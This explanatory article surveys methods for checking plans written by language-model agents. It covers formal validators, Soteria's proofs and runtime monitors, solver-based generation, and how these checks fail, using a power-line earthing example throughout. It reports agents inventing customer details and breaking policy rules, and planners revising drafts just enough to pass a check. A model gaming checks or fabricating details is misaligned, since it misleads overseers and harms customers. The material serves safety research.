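| Monitoring at run time | The next action, given the real results so far | Earlier actions may already have done harm |

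A plan with 20 two-way branches can have about a million paths, so verifiers analyze whole sets of states at once instead of running through each path. For example, a verifier can prove that a rule holds for every reading from zero upwards.

A runtime monitor tests each action against the specification just before execution. Because it uses the real meter reading, it can block E2 when B4 has stuck, which no simulation could have predicted. But it can check only past events and the next action. If its only relevant rule were that B3 and B4 must be open before E2 closes, it would stop the hospital plan at step 4, long after the hospital had lost power. Dantas and colleagues found that monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on language-model agents. It reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches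 of a plan.

### What a sound check guarantees

A check is *sound* if every plan it accepts satisfies the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every plan that does. A check that rejects everything is sound but useless. Soundness usually matters more for safety, because accepting a bad plan can start a dangerous action, while rejecting a good one wastes time.

The checking program can itself have bugs. VAL, the validator that most planning competitions use, is a C++ program with complicated rules for actions that take time, which makes it hard to inspect. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, therefore wrote a validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the plan meets their formal definition of validity. They wrote the definition and the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

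The definition covers conditions that must hold throughout an action, such as a lift door staying closed while the lift travels between floors. It also allows two actions to happen at the same moment only if neither changes a fact that the other requires and neither makes a fact true that the other makes false. Two operators could therefore open B3 and B4 simultaneously, but they could not open B4 while closing E2, because closing E2 requires L2 to be dead, which depends on B4.

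On plans for problems from a 2014 planning competition, the new validator always agreed with VAL. It was slower than VAL but never took more than a second. Abdulaziz and Koller did not prove that the parser, which reads the plan and the rules from a file, works correctly, but they kept it short so that people can inspect it.

Even a flawless proof shows only that the plan meets the specification. If the specification includes the out-of-date diagram, which omits the hospital, a sound check will accept the hospital plan.

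### Validators and the LLM-Modulo proposal

Researchers wrote plan validators for conventional planning software, which searches systematically for a sequence of actions. Early language models gave them a new use. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They proposed that models should suggest plans and leave the judgement to other programs:

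1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Several critics examine it. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether it is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
3. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. The prompt may say only that the plan failed, name one fault or list them all.
4. The model tries again, until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

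The system is sound if its hard critics are sound, even if the model is poor. Whether it finds a plan depends on the model, because the critics can only choose among the plans the model proposes. With VAL's feedback, models solved 82% of tasks in Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10% when researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, because they seldom proposed anything close to a working plan.

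Some language models can now plan. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in the style of a planning competition, many far harder than those in the earlier tests. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner, and it still solved 231 when the names in the tasks were disguised.

The proposal's case for checking plans has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL on every plan because a language model's output is not guaranteed to be valid. Some of the correct plans had more than 200 steps, too many for a person to check reliably by hand. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) keeps the loop and adds another program that infers which goal a plan's actions seem intended to achieve. If that goal differs from the intended one, the model receives this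 information too.

### Soteria: a proof before execution and a monitor during it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies every branch and also uses a runtime monitor. It is for agents that call software tools, such as an airline's customer-service agent. Its specification has two parts.

A *tool contract* gives the precondition and postcondition of one tool. The contract for a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. A *policy rule* constrains the whole sequence of calls. One airline rule allows a call to cancel a reservation only if an earlier call confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any of its flights. Rules can also trace where a value came from. For example, a refund amount must derive from the reservation that the agent looked up, so the agent cannot invent it.

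A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy documents. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the rules and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

**The plan.** The planner writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a diagram of states joined by transitions. A transition makes at most one tool call. A guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far, decides whether the transition may happen. In this form, the power-line plan would look like this:

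| State | Guard | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Open B3 | One end open |
| One end open | | Open B4 | Both ends open |
| Both ends open | | Measure the voltage on L2 | Measured |
| Measured | Reading is zero | | Ready to earth |
| Measured | Reading is above zero | | Stopped |
| Ready to earth | | Close E2 | Done |

**The proof.** Soteria translates the plan and the rules into statements for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which tries to prove three properties.

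- *Every call respects its contract.* Let Σ(s) describe everything that could be true when the plan reaches state s, let g be the guard and let P be the tool's precondition. Dafny must prove that Σ(s) and g together imply P.
- *The plan cannot get stuck.* In each state, Σ(s) must imply that at least one guard is true, and every state must be reachable. If the power-line plan had no branch for a reading above zero, Dafny would reject it, because the crew could be left with two open breakers and no next step.
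- *Every path obeys the policy rules.* For the proof, Soteria adds an imaginary log that numbers each call and records its arguments and result. If a plan cancels a reservation without checking for flown flights, the log contains a cancellation but no earlier check, and the proof fails.

The error message identifies the broken rule, and the planner can revise the plan up to eight times. Planners succeed more often when they can build on *sub-plans*, procedures such as "cancel" or "refund" that Dafny has already verified. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without.

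Soteria's monitor tests each call before it runs, for two reasons. A proof covers only the plan, which the language model may not follow. Also, if no version of the plan passes every proof, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one. The monitor checks the call's precondition, adds the proposed call to the record of real calls, and blocks the call if the longer record would break a rule. After the call, it compares the result with the postcondition. If they disagree, Soteria stops, because the contract was wrong and the proof relied on it. At the end of the task, the monitor looks for required actions that never happened.

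When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. For example, an agent that tries to cancel before checking for flown flights learns that it must check first. It then checks and, if the customer has flown none, tries to cancel again. Agents with only a monitor have no plan to return to.

The agent may normally make calls outside the plan as long as they break no rule. A strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls the plan permits at each point. The strict mode seems better suited to switching a power line, where improvised steps are rarely desirable.

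### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 involving files, documents and a computer terminal. They compared Soteria with an agent that had no safeguard, with a language-model judge (NeMo Guardrails) and with two rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models:

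| Tasks | No safeguard, completed | No safeguard, success | Best alternative, success | Soteria, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules with any model, while the other methods avoided violations in 41.9% to 93.0% of tasks. Soteria's perfect score is less surprising because its monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some of the rules while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative, since a system could avoid violations by doing nothing.

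Part of the improvement came from guiding the model rather than blocking bad calls. Without a safeguard, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a shop task and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required a change. With Soteria's plan to follow, it made the expected change in all of them.

The monitor prevented more violations than the proof did. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke 13 rules with an unverified plan, 10 after verification and 12 after sub-plans were added. The monitor reduced violations to zero and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%.

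For this model, Soteria's advantage over a good rule-based monitor is uncertain. In five repeated runs with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of airline tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. Soteria was also expensive in conversations because it made a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a safeguard. Tasks with files and a terminal needed only one plan, and Soteria cost less than half as much on these as the agent without a safeguard.

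The guarantee depends on the tools behaving as their contracts say. A contract might promise that the command "open B3" opens the breaker, but the breaker can jam. The monitor would detect this only if the result included a reliable reading of the breaker's position. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, such as "repeat the test until the reading is zero".

### Two other ways to divide the work

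In Soteria, the language model writes the plan in a formal language, and people approve the rules. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with plans in ordinary English and uses GPT-4o or GPT-5 to translate both the plan and its goal into formal language. The plan becomes a Kripke structure, a set of states with transitions between them and a list of the facts true in each state. The goal becomes an LTL formula requiring that the desired facts eventually hold. NuSMV, a model checker, then searches the structure for a run that violates the formula.

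Ramani and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same plans directly.

| Model | Right verdict after translation | Right verdict by direct judgement | No usable translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 80.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 99.6% | 6.9% |

The accuracy after translation leaves out the unusable cases, and counting them as wrong lowers GPT-5's figure to about 89%. The formal route was therefore less accurate than GPT-5's direct judgment, even though NuSMV applies its rules exactly. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. If a language model translated "open B1" as "open B3", NuSMV could prove that the hospital keeps its supply when B3 is opened, but the operators would open B1.

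A planner that writes its plans in a fixed schema avoids this danger, because an ordinary program can translate them. Someone still has to formalise the rules, but people can review them once and reuse them for every plan.

SafeRun gives the language model much less to do. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRun*, built it to write training schedules for runners, who can injure themselves by doing too much. The model reads the runner's request and may call only a fixed set of functions, such as one that sets the type of training for a given day. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then fills in the schedule. Five rules are built into the solver:

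- at most two hard sessions a week
- no hard sessions on consecutive days
- a maximum weekly distance
- no more than half of the week's distance in one day
- no more than a tenth of the week's distance in hard sessions

In a 40-kilometre week, for example, hard sessions may total at most 4 kilometres and no day may exceed 20. If a request conflicts with the rules, the solver reports this and the model tries a different set of calls, up to five times in all.

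Chen and colleagues tested five models on 400 combinations of a request and a runner. When the prompt listed the rules and the model wrote the schedule itself, an average of 79.1% of schedules were safe, ranging from 62.0% for Qwen3.5 to 99.8% for GPT-5. The average was 97.6% when the model could write and run its own code. With SafeRun, the rate was 100% for every model. SafeRun's schedules also followed the runners' wishes about as well as those made with the models' own code; another language model scored them 81.5 and 80.3 out of 100, respectively. Every request in the test had at least one safe solution, so the results do not show how SafeRun handles a runner who asks for something dangerous.

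In the power-line example, the model would give such a solver only the line to isolate, and the solver would find a safe sequence of switching steps. If the solver had a correct diagram and a rule about the hospital, it could not produce either wrong plan. The model could still name L3 instead of L2, however. The solver would then find a safe way to isolate L3, and the crew would go to work on L2 while it was still live. A check on the request, such as comparing the line with the crew's work order, would catch that mistake.

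A solver also needs a complete formal description of the problem, which engineers may not be able to write. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a conventional solver is far more efficient where one exists. They intend their own approach for problems that no solver covers, where separate critics can still detect particular faults in a plan.

### Why a language model is not a deterministic check

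Some systems use a language model as the checker and formal logic only as an aid. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a model to translate a robot's task into an LTL formula and a program to confirm that the formula is well-formed. The model then reads the plan a few steps at a time, using the facts named in the formula as a guide. It decides whether to keep, move or remove each action or insert a missing one, but no program tests the plan against the formula.

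Such a test might not have caught much anyway. The example formula for making tea requires only that the robot eventually heat water, add tea and serve, in any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it.

A model used as a judge can be very accurate, as GPT-5's 99.6% shows, and fixing the seed and the server can make its verdicts repeatable. But nobody can write down which plans it will accept, so nobody can prove that it will reject every plan that earths a live line. It may also miss the same errors as the planner, as models from different companies often do. In He and colleagues' airline tasks, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 broke 11 rules without a safeguard and 11 with the same model judging every call. In an earlier experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the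 same colour, and then criticise its own answers. It did worse than with a single attempt because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

A model can undermine a deterministic check even if it only passes the input to the check. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1 passes a text to checking programs. The system wrongly accepted 23 texts because GPT-4.1 had altered them instead of copying them exactly. The software around a planner should therefore send the plan directly to the check and execute the same copy that passed.

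## What a passed check does not show

A sound plan check accepts only plans that satisfy its specification. But people write the specification, sometimes with a language model's help, and they can leave things out or get them wrong. The network can also change after the check has finished. In the power-line example, a dangerous plan could pass in four ways:

| Fault | Example | Why the plan passes |
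|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nobody wrote that the hospital must keep its supply | The hospital plan breaks no rule |
| Mistranslated rule | "Close E2 only if L2 is dead" became "if L2 is dead, E2 may close" | The second rule places no limit on a live line |
| Wrong model of the network | A breaker that feeds L2 is missing from the diagram | L2 is dead in the simulation but live in reality |
| Later change | A colleague closes B4 again after the voltage test | The simulation assumed that nobody else would operate the network |

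### Missing and mistranslated rules

A check with no rule about the hospital accepts the hospital plan just as it would a correct one, so its output does not show that a rule is missing. Many tools can have the same gap. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems for verifying or controlling agents, and none fully tests whether a credential the agent supplies, such as an account number, is genuine.

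A mistranslated rule can look right to a reader. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had each of six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical translation read "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This formula restricts nothing once either condition holds, so a system that permits the override under those conditions still satisfies it.

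Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were right, and four of the six models got it wrong on all five attempts. A vote among the models would therefore probably have produced a wrong rule. For the power line, the same mistake turns G(closing E2 permitted → L2 dead) into G(L2 dead → closing E2 permitted), which allows the early-earthing plan.

Another requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. Many translations included only half of this. Such omissions were the most common error in the study, with 32 cases, and in 23 cases the formula could hold even when the system broke the requirement.

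Over all 15 requirements, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model, with 83% right on the first try, and GPT 5-mini was the least accurate, with 63%. GPT 5.2 was also the least consistent. Only 37% of its pairs of repeated translations had the same form, partly because it wrote the same rule in several correct ways.

Engineers can catch a reversed rule by running the check on a plan they know to be dangerous. If the check accepts the early-earthing plan, something is wrong with the rules. This test can reveal a missing rule only if somebody has already thought of the danger.

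### How often models get the meaning right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning on one benchmark. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4o scored 24.8% and Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task, scored 34.2%.

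The models had to describe the starting state and goal of toy problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. They received the rules for the actions, so the benchmark does not measure how well models write safety rules. Zuo and colleagues converted each description and a reference answer into graphs, and counted the description as correct if both graphs represented the same problem. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o described, but most of these were not the problems it had been given.

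The figures are also out of date for the best models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 tasks from the same benchmark and let each model revise its draft up to twice. Claude Opus 4.7 got every task right, and GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, depending on whether the prompt included a worked example. Models can also handle informal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used goals that video-game testers had written in their own words, and every model translated more than 92% of them correctly. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and gaps in the formal model of the game.

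Temporal rules remain harder, especially when their meaning depends on context. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system for such rules, and *LTLGuard* (2026) helps small models by enforcing a grammar and providing relevant examples.

| Task | Translator | Well-formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy planning problems, 2024 | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Same benchmark, 2026 | GPT-4.1 mini | 97% to 100% | 27% to 42% |
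| Same benchmark, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% to 98% |
| Same benchmark, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal rules that depend on context | NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Temporal rules, with LTLGuard | Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 38.5% |

The last two rows involve specialised or small models, and the leading models of late 2026 might do much better. But automatic tests did little to distinguish right translations from wrong ones. In the NeuroNL2LTL experiment, 86.2% of the formulas were well-formed, possible to satisfy and possible to break, but fewer than a third of those can have had the intended meaning.

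Rosa and colleagues used stronger tests. A draft had to parse, fit the rules for the actions, lead to a plan that the validator VAL accepted, and be approved by a language-model critic. When GPT-4.1 mini was given a worked example, 20% of its drafts passed every test but described the wrong problem. In a manual audit of 24 drafts, the critic agreed with the human verdict on only 13, about as many as expected from a coin toss.

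The gap between passing the tests and matching the reference was largest on problems with durations and quantities, which are closer to real switching work. GPT-5.5's drafts passed every test at least 97% of the time but matched the reference in only 7% to 13% of cases. The comparison for these problems was strict enough that a draft could fail it and still be faithful to the request, so the true error rate is unknown.

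### A breaker missing from the diagram

Even perfectly translated rules depend on facts about the network. Suppose a contractor has installed a new breaker, B5, which connects L2 to a third source of supply, and nobody has added it to the diagram. Three planners read the diagram and all propose the usual plan: open B3, open B4, confirm zero voltage, close E2. That plan was correct before B5 was installed, but now it leaves out a breaker that connects L2 to a supply.

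The engineers built the plan check from the same diagram. In its model of the network, L2 is live only if current can reach it through B3 or B4. After step 2 neither path is left, so L2 is dead in the simulation. The simulated voltage test therefore passes, and the check accepts the plan. Planning software usually treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so omitting B5 has the same effect as stating that it does not exist.

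| Safeguard | Where its information comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | List of devices taken from the diagram | Plan is valid |
| Consensus of three planners | The diagram | Unanimous |
| Plan check | Network model built from the diagram | Accepted |
| Voltage reading during execution | The line itself | Step 4 blocked |

When the crew reaches step 3, the meter shows that L2 is still live. A runtime monitor that requires a zero reading then blocks E2 from closing, and a person has to find out where the current is coming from. This works only if the monitor uses the meter. If it infers from the positions of B3 and B4 that the line is dead, it too relies on the diagram and will let E2 close.

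The first three safeguards use different methods but all rely on the same diagram. Choosing planners from different companies reduces their shared errors only a little, and no choice of model can correct an error in the diagram. Adding a fourth planner or a second checking program would only test whether they all read the diagram the same way. An independent safeguard needs information from another source, such as a meter, a site inspection or the contractor's own records.

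That information must also concern the fact in doubt. If the diagram omits the hospital instead of B5, the hospital plan does make L2 dead, and the meter correctly reads zero. Before opening B1, the crew would need information about what it supplies to catch that mistake.

### Two calculations with one misreading

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) documents a real failure of this kind. Rovai built software to compare two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and GCAT. The software calculated every published count twice, once with a Python program that read the catalogue files and once with queries to a database of 2.3 million facts. If the two results differed, it stopped with an error.

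The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both methods gave 932, but the figure after all corrections was 220.

Both methods had imported the same list of GCAT status codes that meant "gone", and both treated every other code as "still in orbit". Some of those other codes mark the end of one phase of a flight. For example, GCAT's record for Gemini 8 ends when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. The software counted this as a disagreement, although the two records are compatible. Docking and attachment codes alone accounted for 500 of the 932 disagreements.

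Rovai found the error by reading GCAT's definitions and published a corrected count of 261 disagreements, but 42 of those were false. The correction treated exploded and collided objects as destroyed, although GCAT follows many of them through later phases in a separate file that the software had never read. Rovai had built three new checks to prevent a repeat of the first error, but none of them flagged the second.

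Rovai then tested whether language models would write a more independent check. He showed the faulty code to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked them to write a second calculation. Some versions of the request barred them from reusing any of the code, and some also included GCAT's definitions. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions in the prompt. Only one program would have exposed the fault, because it stopped and listed the unclassified status codes.

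These percentages come from one faulty program and three models from one company, so they may not carry over to other tasks. But an engineer who shows a language model the planner's network model and asks for a separate plan check makes a very similar request. The danger is probably greater if one language model writes both the plans and the rules. If it misreads "only if", it could propose earthing a live line and also write the rule that allows it.

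### When the network changes after the check

A plan check uses a snapshot of the system's state. If the snapshot was taken at 9:00 and another crew closes a breaker at 9:10, a plan that passed may no longer be safe. Checking each step again just before it runs leaves less time for such changes but does not rule them out. For example, if B5 is open during the voltage test, the meter reads zero, but somebody could still close B5 in the seconds before E2 closes.

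The remedy is to stop the state from changing, which OSHA's procedure does by requiring crews to lock switches open and disable automatic reclosing. Software can do something similar by reserving the devices in a plan, so that no other program can operate them until the plan has finished, and by letting an approval expire after a few minutes. However, nobody can lock a breaker they don't know about. If B5 closes after E2 has closed, the earth connection protects the crew.

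### Retrying until a plan passes

When a check rejects a plan, the system usually asks the planner for another. After enough retries, even a small gap in the check creates a large risk that a flawed plan will pass.

The share of passed plans that are bad depends on the planner as well as the check. Suppose the check accepts every good plan, and that out of 100 drafts, 80 are good, 15 are bad and rejected, and 5 are bad but pass. Then 5 of the 85 passed plans are bad, or 5.9%. On a harder request, suppose only 10 drafts are good, 85 are bad and rejected, and 5 are bad but pass. Then 5 of the 15 passed plans are bad, or one third. In general, if g is the share of all drafts that are good and m is the share of all drafts that are bad but pass, the bad share of passed plans is m / (g + m).

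The check in the second case is better. It misses 5 of 90 bad drafts, or about 6%, compared with 5 of 20, or 25%, in the first. But a larger share of the drafts it passes are bad, because there are so few good ones.

| Drafts: good, caught, missed | Bad plans executed per 100 requests, one attempt | Bad plans executed per 100 requests, retrying until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 5 | 5.9 |
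| 10%, 85%, 5% | 5 | 33 |
| 0%, 95%, 5% | 5 | 100 |

The last row describes a request for which the planner never finds a good plan, perhaps because none exists. With one attempt, the system abstains 95% of the time. With up to ten attempts, a bad plan gets through 40% of the time, and with no limit it always does.

A planner's average performance hides this, because plans that need more attempts are more likely to be bad. If half of all requests are like the first row and half like the second, 10% of plans that pass at the first attempt are bad, compared with 29% of those that pass only at the third, since a request that has already failed twice is probably a hard one. It therefore makes sense to set a low limit on retries, record how many each plan needed and send the difficult requests to a person.

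These figures assume that every draft is a fresh sample, but the planner usually learns which rule it broke. It may then fix the real fault or change the draft just enough to pass. Rosa and colleagues saw some of both. On the toy planning problems, without a worked example, feedback raised the share of GPT-4.1 mini's drafts that passed every test by 17 percentage points, but the share with the right meaning by only 8. On a set of transport and satellite problems, the share that passed rose from 40% to 42% with feedback, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

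### When blocking does not lead to safe completion

A monitor can also block a bad action and leave the agent with no good alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A verifier checked each action before it ran. In the best case it intercepted 94% of the actions that broke a rule, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely.

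This result is much weaker evidence against checking than it seems, because the verifier was the same language model as the agent, not a deterministic program. Even when the prompt listed the safety rules, the model had to judge for itself whether an action broke them. The agents also performed poorly without a verifier, completing 5% to 29% of tasks, and at most 2.6% without breaking a rule. Adding a verifier with the rules in its prompt did not lower the share of safe completions in any of the four combinations of model and task, but it used two to nearly three times as many tokens.

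Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop tasks occurred because the agent made up a customer's or an order's details instead of obtaining them. A verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether a detail is genuine. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier result. After being blocked, the agents seldom found an acceptable way to continue. The models' limited ability probably explains much of this, and Sah and colleagues note that larger models may recover better.

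Dantas and colleagues consider the finding important but give it their lowest certainty grade because it rests on a single, unreplicated study. They mention two other benchmarks on which agents often finish tasks unsafely, but neither tested the effect of blocking.

Researchers in verified planning reply that a safeguard should block forbidden actions and also offer the agent a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe one such system, Agent-C, which translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to steer the model towards a permitted tool call as it writes. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria, which gives a blocked agent a plan to return to, also raised both safety and completion. Both systems ran on much stronger models than the two that Sah and colleagues tested, so nobody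 yet knows how much of the difference in results comes from the safeguards rather than the models.

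## Combining the layers and estimating the remaining risk

A control room that uses all three techniques has to choose their order, decide what to do with rejected plans, and estimate how often a bad plan will get past them all.

### A complete decision path

For the power-line job, the path could run like this:

1. Ordinary software fills in facts that already exist elsewhere, such as the line on the work order and the present position of each breaker.
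2. The planner reasons freely, then writes its plan under the schema.
3. Cheap checks confirm that the output is complete and valid, and that it concerns the right line.
4. Two other planners receive the same request. The system continues only if all three plans match after normalising.
5. The full plan check simulates the agreed plan against the rules.
6. The runtime monitor tests each step against live readings just before the step runs.

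Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) shows why the first and third steps are worth having. It describes a system that summarized industrial shift logs as JSON. In the first version, a single prompt produced the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had actual content in every required section.

The engineers then had software fill in every field whose value was already in the log, more than half of the total, and left only the judgements to the model. With this change and fixes for shifts in which the operator had logged nothing, all 15 test logs met the requirement, though the logs were synthetic. Software can likewise copy "L2" from the work order into the plan's goal, so that the model cannot replace it with L3.

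The layers are ordered mostly by how long they take to run. The fastest checks take almost no time, so they come before the extra model calls. A slow plan check, such as one that calculates power flows, should come after the vote so that it runs on one plan instead of three. A check as fast as SAGE's could run on every draft before the vote.

The vote and the check can run in either order without changing which plans are approved, as long as the vote still counts the rejected drafts. If the check rejects two of three drafts and the vote counts only the remaining one, that plan passes automatically because there is no other draft to compare it with.

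| Layer | Reason for rejection | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The model hit its token limit, or refused | One new draft after a truncation, a person after a refusal |
| Cheap checks | Unknown device or wrong line | One new draft with the error message, then a person |
| Consensus | The planners disagree | A person sees the competing plans |
| Plan check | The plan breaks a rule | One revised plan, which goes back to the cheap checks |
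| Runtime monitor | A reading contradicts the plan | The system sends no more commands and calls the control room |

A revised plan has to go through the vote again, because when one planner repairs a plan that the check rejected, the other two have not voted on the new version. Every retry adds risk, so a single limit on retries should cover the whole pipeline.

Each layer also needs the information its decision depends on. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this with commands to industrial machines. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe if the light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, and unsafe if it is blocked. They built 15 pairs of cases with identical commands, where the machine's state made the command safe in one case and unsafe in the other.

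Without the machine's state, none of four small open models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when the prompt contained the safety rules. One model allowed every command and was right 34% of the time. Another denied every command and was right 66% of the time, only because the test had more unsafe cases. With the state added, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. Extra voters would not have helped while the state was missing, so it makes sense to check what information the planners receive before adding more of them. Taukoor and colleagues also recommend letting the model defer when it lacks the information to decide.

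### Records, cost and delay

CISA advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to give the AI an identity in the logs distinct from any human user's. To replay a decision, investigators would also need the network snapshot, the model and rule versions, the seed, and every draft, including rejected ones.

Some log entries can warn of trouble before anything goes wrong. When the model in Microsoft's system changes a value it was supposed to copy, the software keeps the original and logs the attempt. The system also records whether a section is empty because nothing happened or because something failed. A planner's log likewise needs to show whether a meter read zero or sent no reading.

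Three planners cost about three times as much as one. If they run in parallel, they take as long as the slowest one. Under a unanimity rule, the system could instead run them one at a time and stop at the first disagreement, which saves calls but takes longer. Neither the cost nor the delay matters much for maintenance work planned a day ahead. Timing matters more for the runtime monitor, because CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control. The monitor should therefore be a small on-site program that never waits for a remote model.

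### The remaining risk as a chain

Let W mean that the first planner's plan is wrong, A that the other two planners propose the same plan, and C that the check passes it. The chance that a bad plan reaches execution is

P(W) × P(A | W) × P(C | W and A),

where the bar means "given". The formula holds however strongly the layers' failures are related, but only if each rate comes from plans that got through the layers before it.

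Suppose engineers label the results of 10,000 requests and find that each planner is wrong on 10% of them. The check passes 50 of the first planner's 1,000 wrong plans, or 5%. Multiplying these separately measured rates gives 10% × (10% × 10%) × 5% = 0.005%, or one bad plan in 20,000 requests.

Now suppose they follow the plans through the layers and count:

| Stage reached | Right plans | Wrong plans |
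|---|---|---|
| The first planner proposes it | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| All three planners agree on it | 7,500 | 100 |
| The check also passes it | 7,400 | 40 |

The first planner gets 10% of requests wrong, the other planners agree with 10% of those wrong plans, and the check passes 40% of the wrong plans that all three agree on. The chain therefore lets through a bad plan in 10% × 10% × 40% = 0.4% of requests, or one in 250. The first estimate was 80 times too low. It was off by a factor of 10 because it assumed that the planners err independently, and by a further factor of 8 because it underestimated how many of these wrong plans the check passes.

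The counts are invented, but there is reason to expect the check to do worse on agreed plans. A random slip, such as closing E2 too early, is unlikely to appear in all three plans, so the vote removes most of the slips that the check would have caught anyway. The wrong plans that pass the vote are more likely to come from a shared source, such as the out-of-date diagram, which may cause the check to miss the error too.

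The monitor adds a fourth factor, the share of the 40 bad plans that it fails to stop. A monitor that reads the meter would stop the plans that leave L2 live, but not the hospital plan.

Later factors are hard to measure because few bad plans get that far. Even with 10,000 labelled requests, the 40% is estimated from only 100 plans and has a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 50%. A test of 300 requests would produce about three such plans. Engineers can get more bad plans by planting faults. They could delete a breaker from a copy of the diagram, give that copy to both the planners and the check, and count the bad plans that get through. This shows how the layers handle the fault, but not how often it occurs.

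Multiplying separate figures is legitimate in one case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than that it has a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the check, including its rules and its model of the network, has no fault that would let a bad plan through. If the planner's 10% error rate is the same whether or not the check is faultless, at most 10% × 1% = 0.1% of requests end in a bad plan.

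The 99% confidence is hard to justify. A proof can support it for the program's logic, but few people could be 99% sure that a diagram of a large network has no dangerous omissions.

### Whether consensus earns its cost

The vote reduces the number of bad plans that get past the check from 50 to 40. If the check passes the same share of good plans with or without the vote, the vote also sends about 1,480 good plans to the fallback. The share of bad plans among those the system executes therefore hardly changes, falling from 0.56% to 0.54%. If errors were independent, the vote would cut the 50 bad plans to fewer than one.

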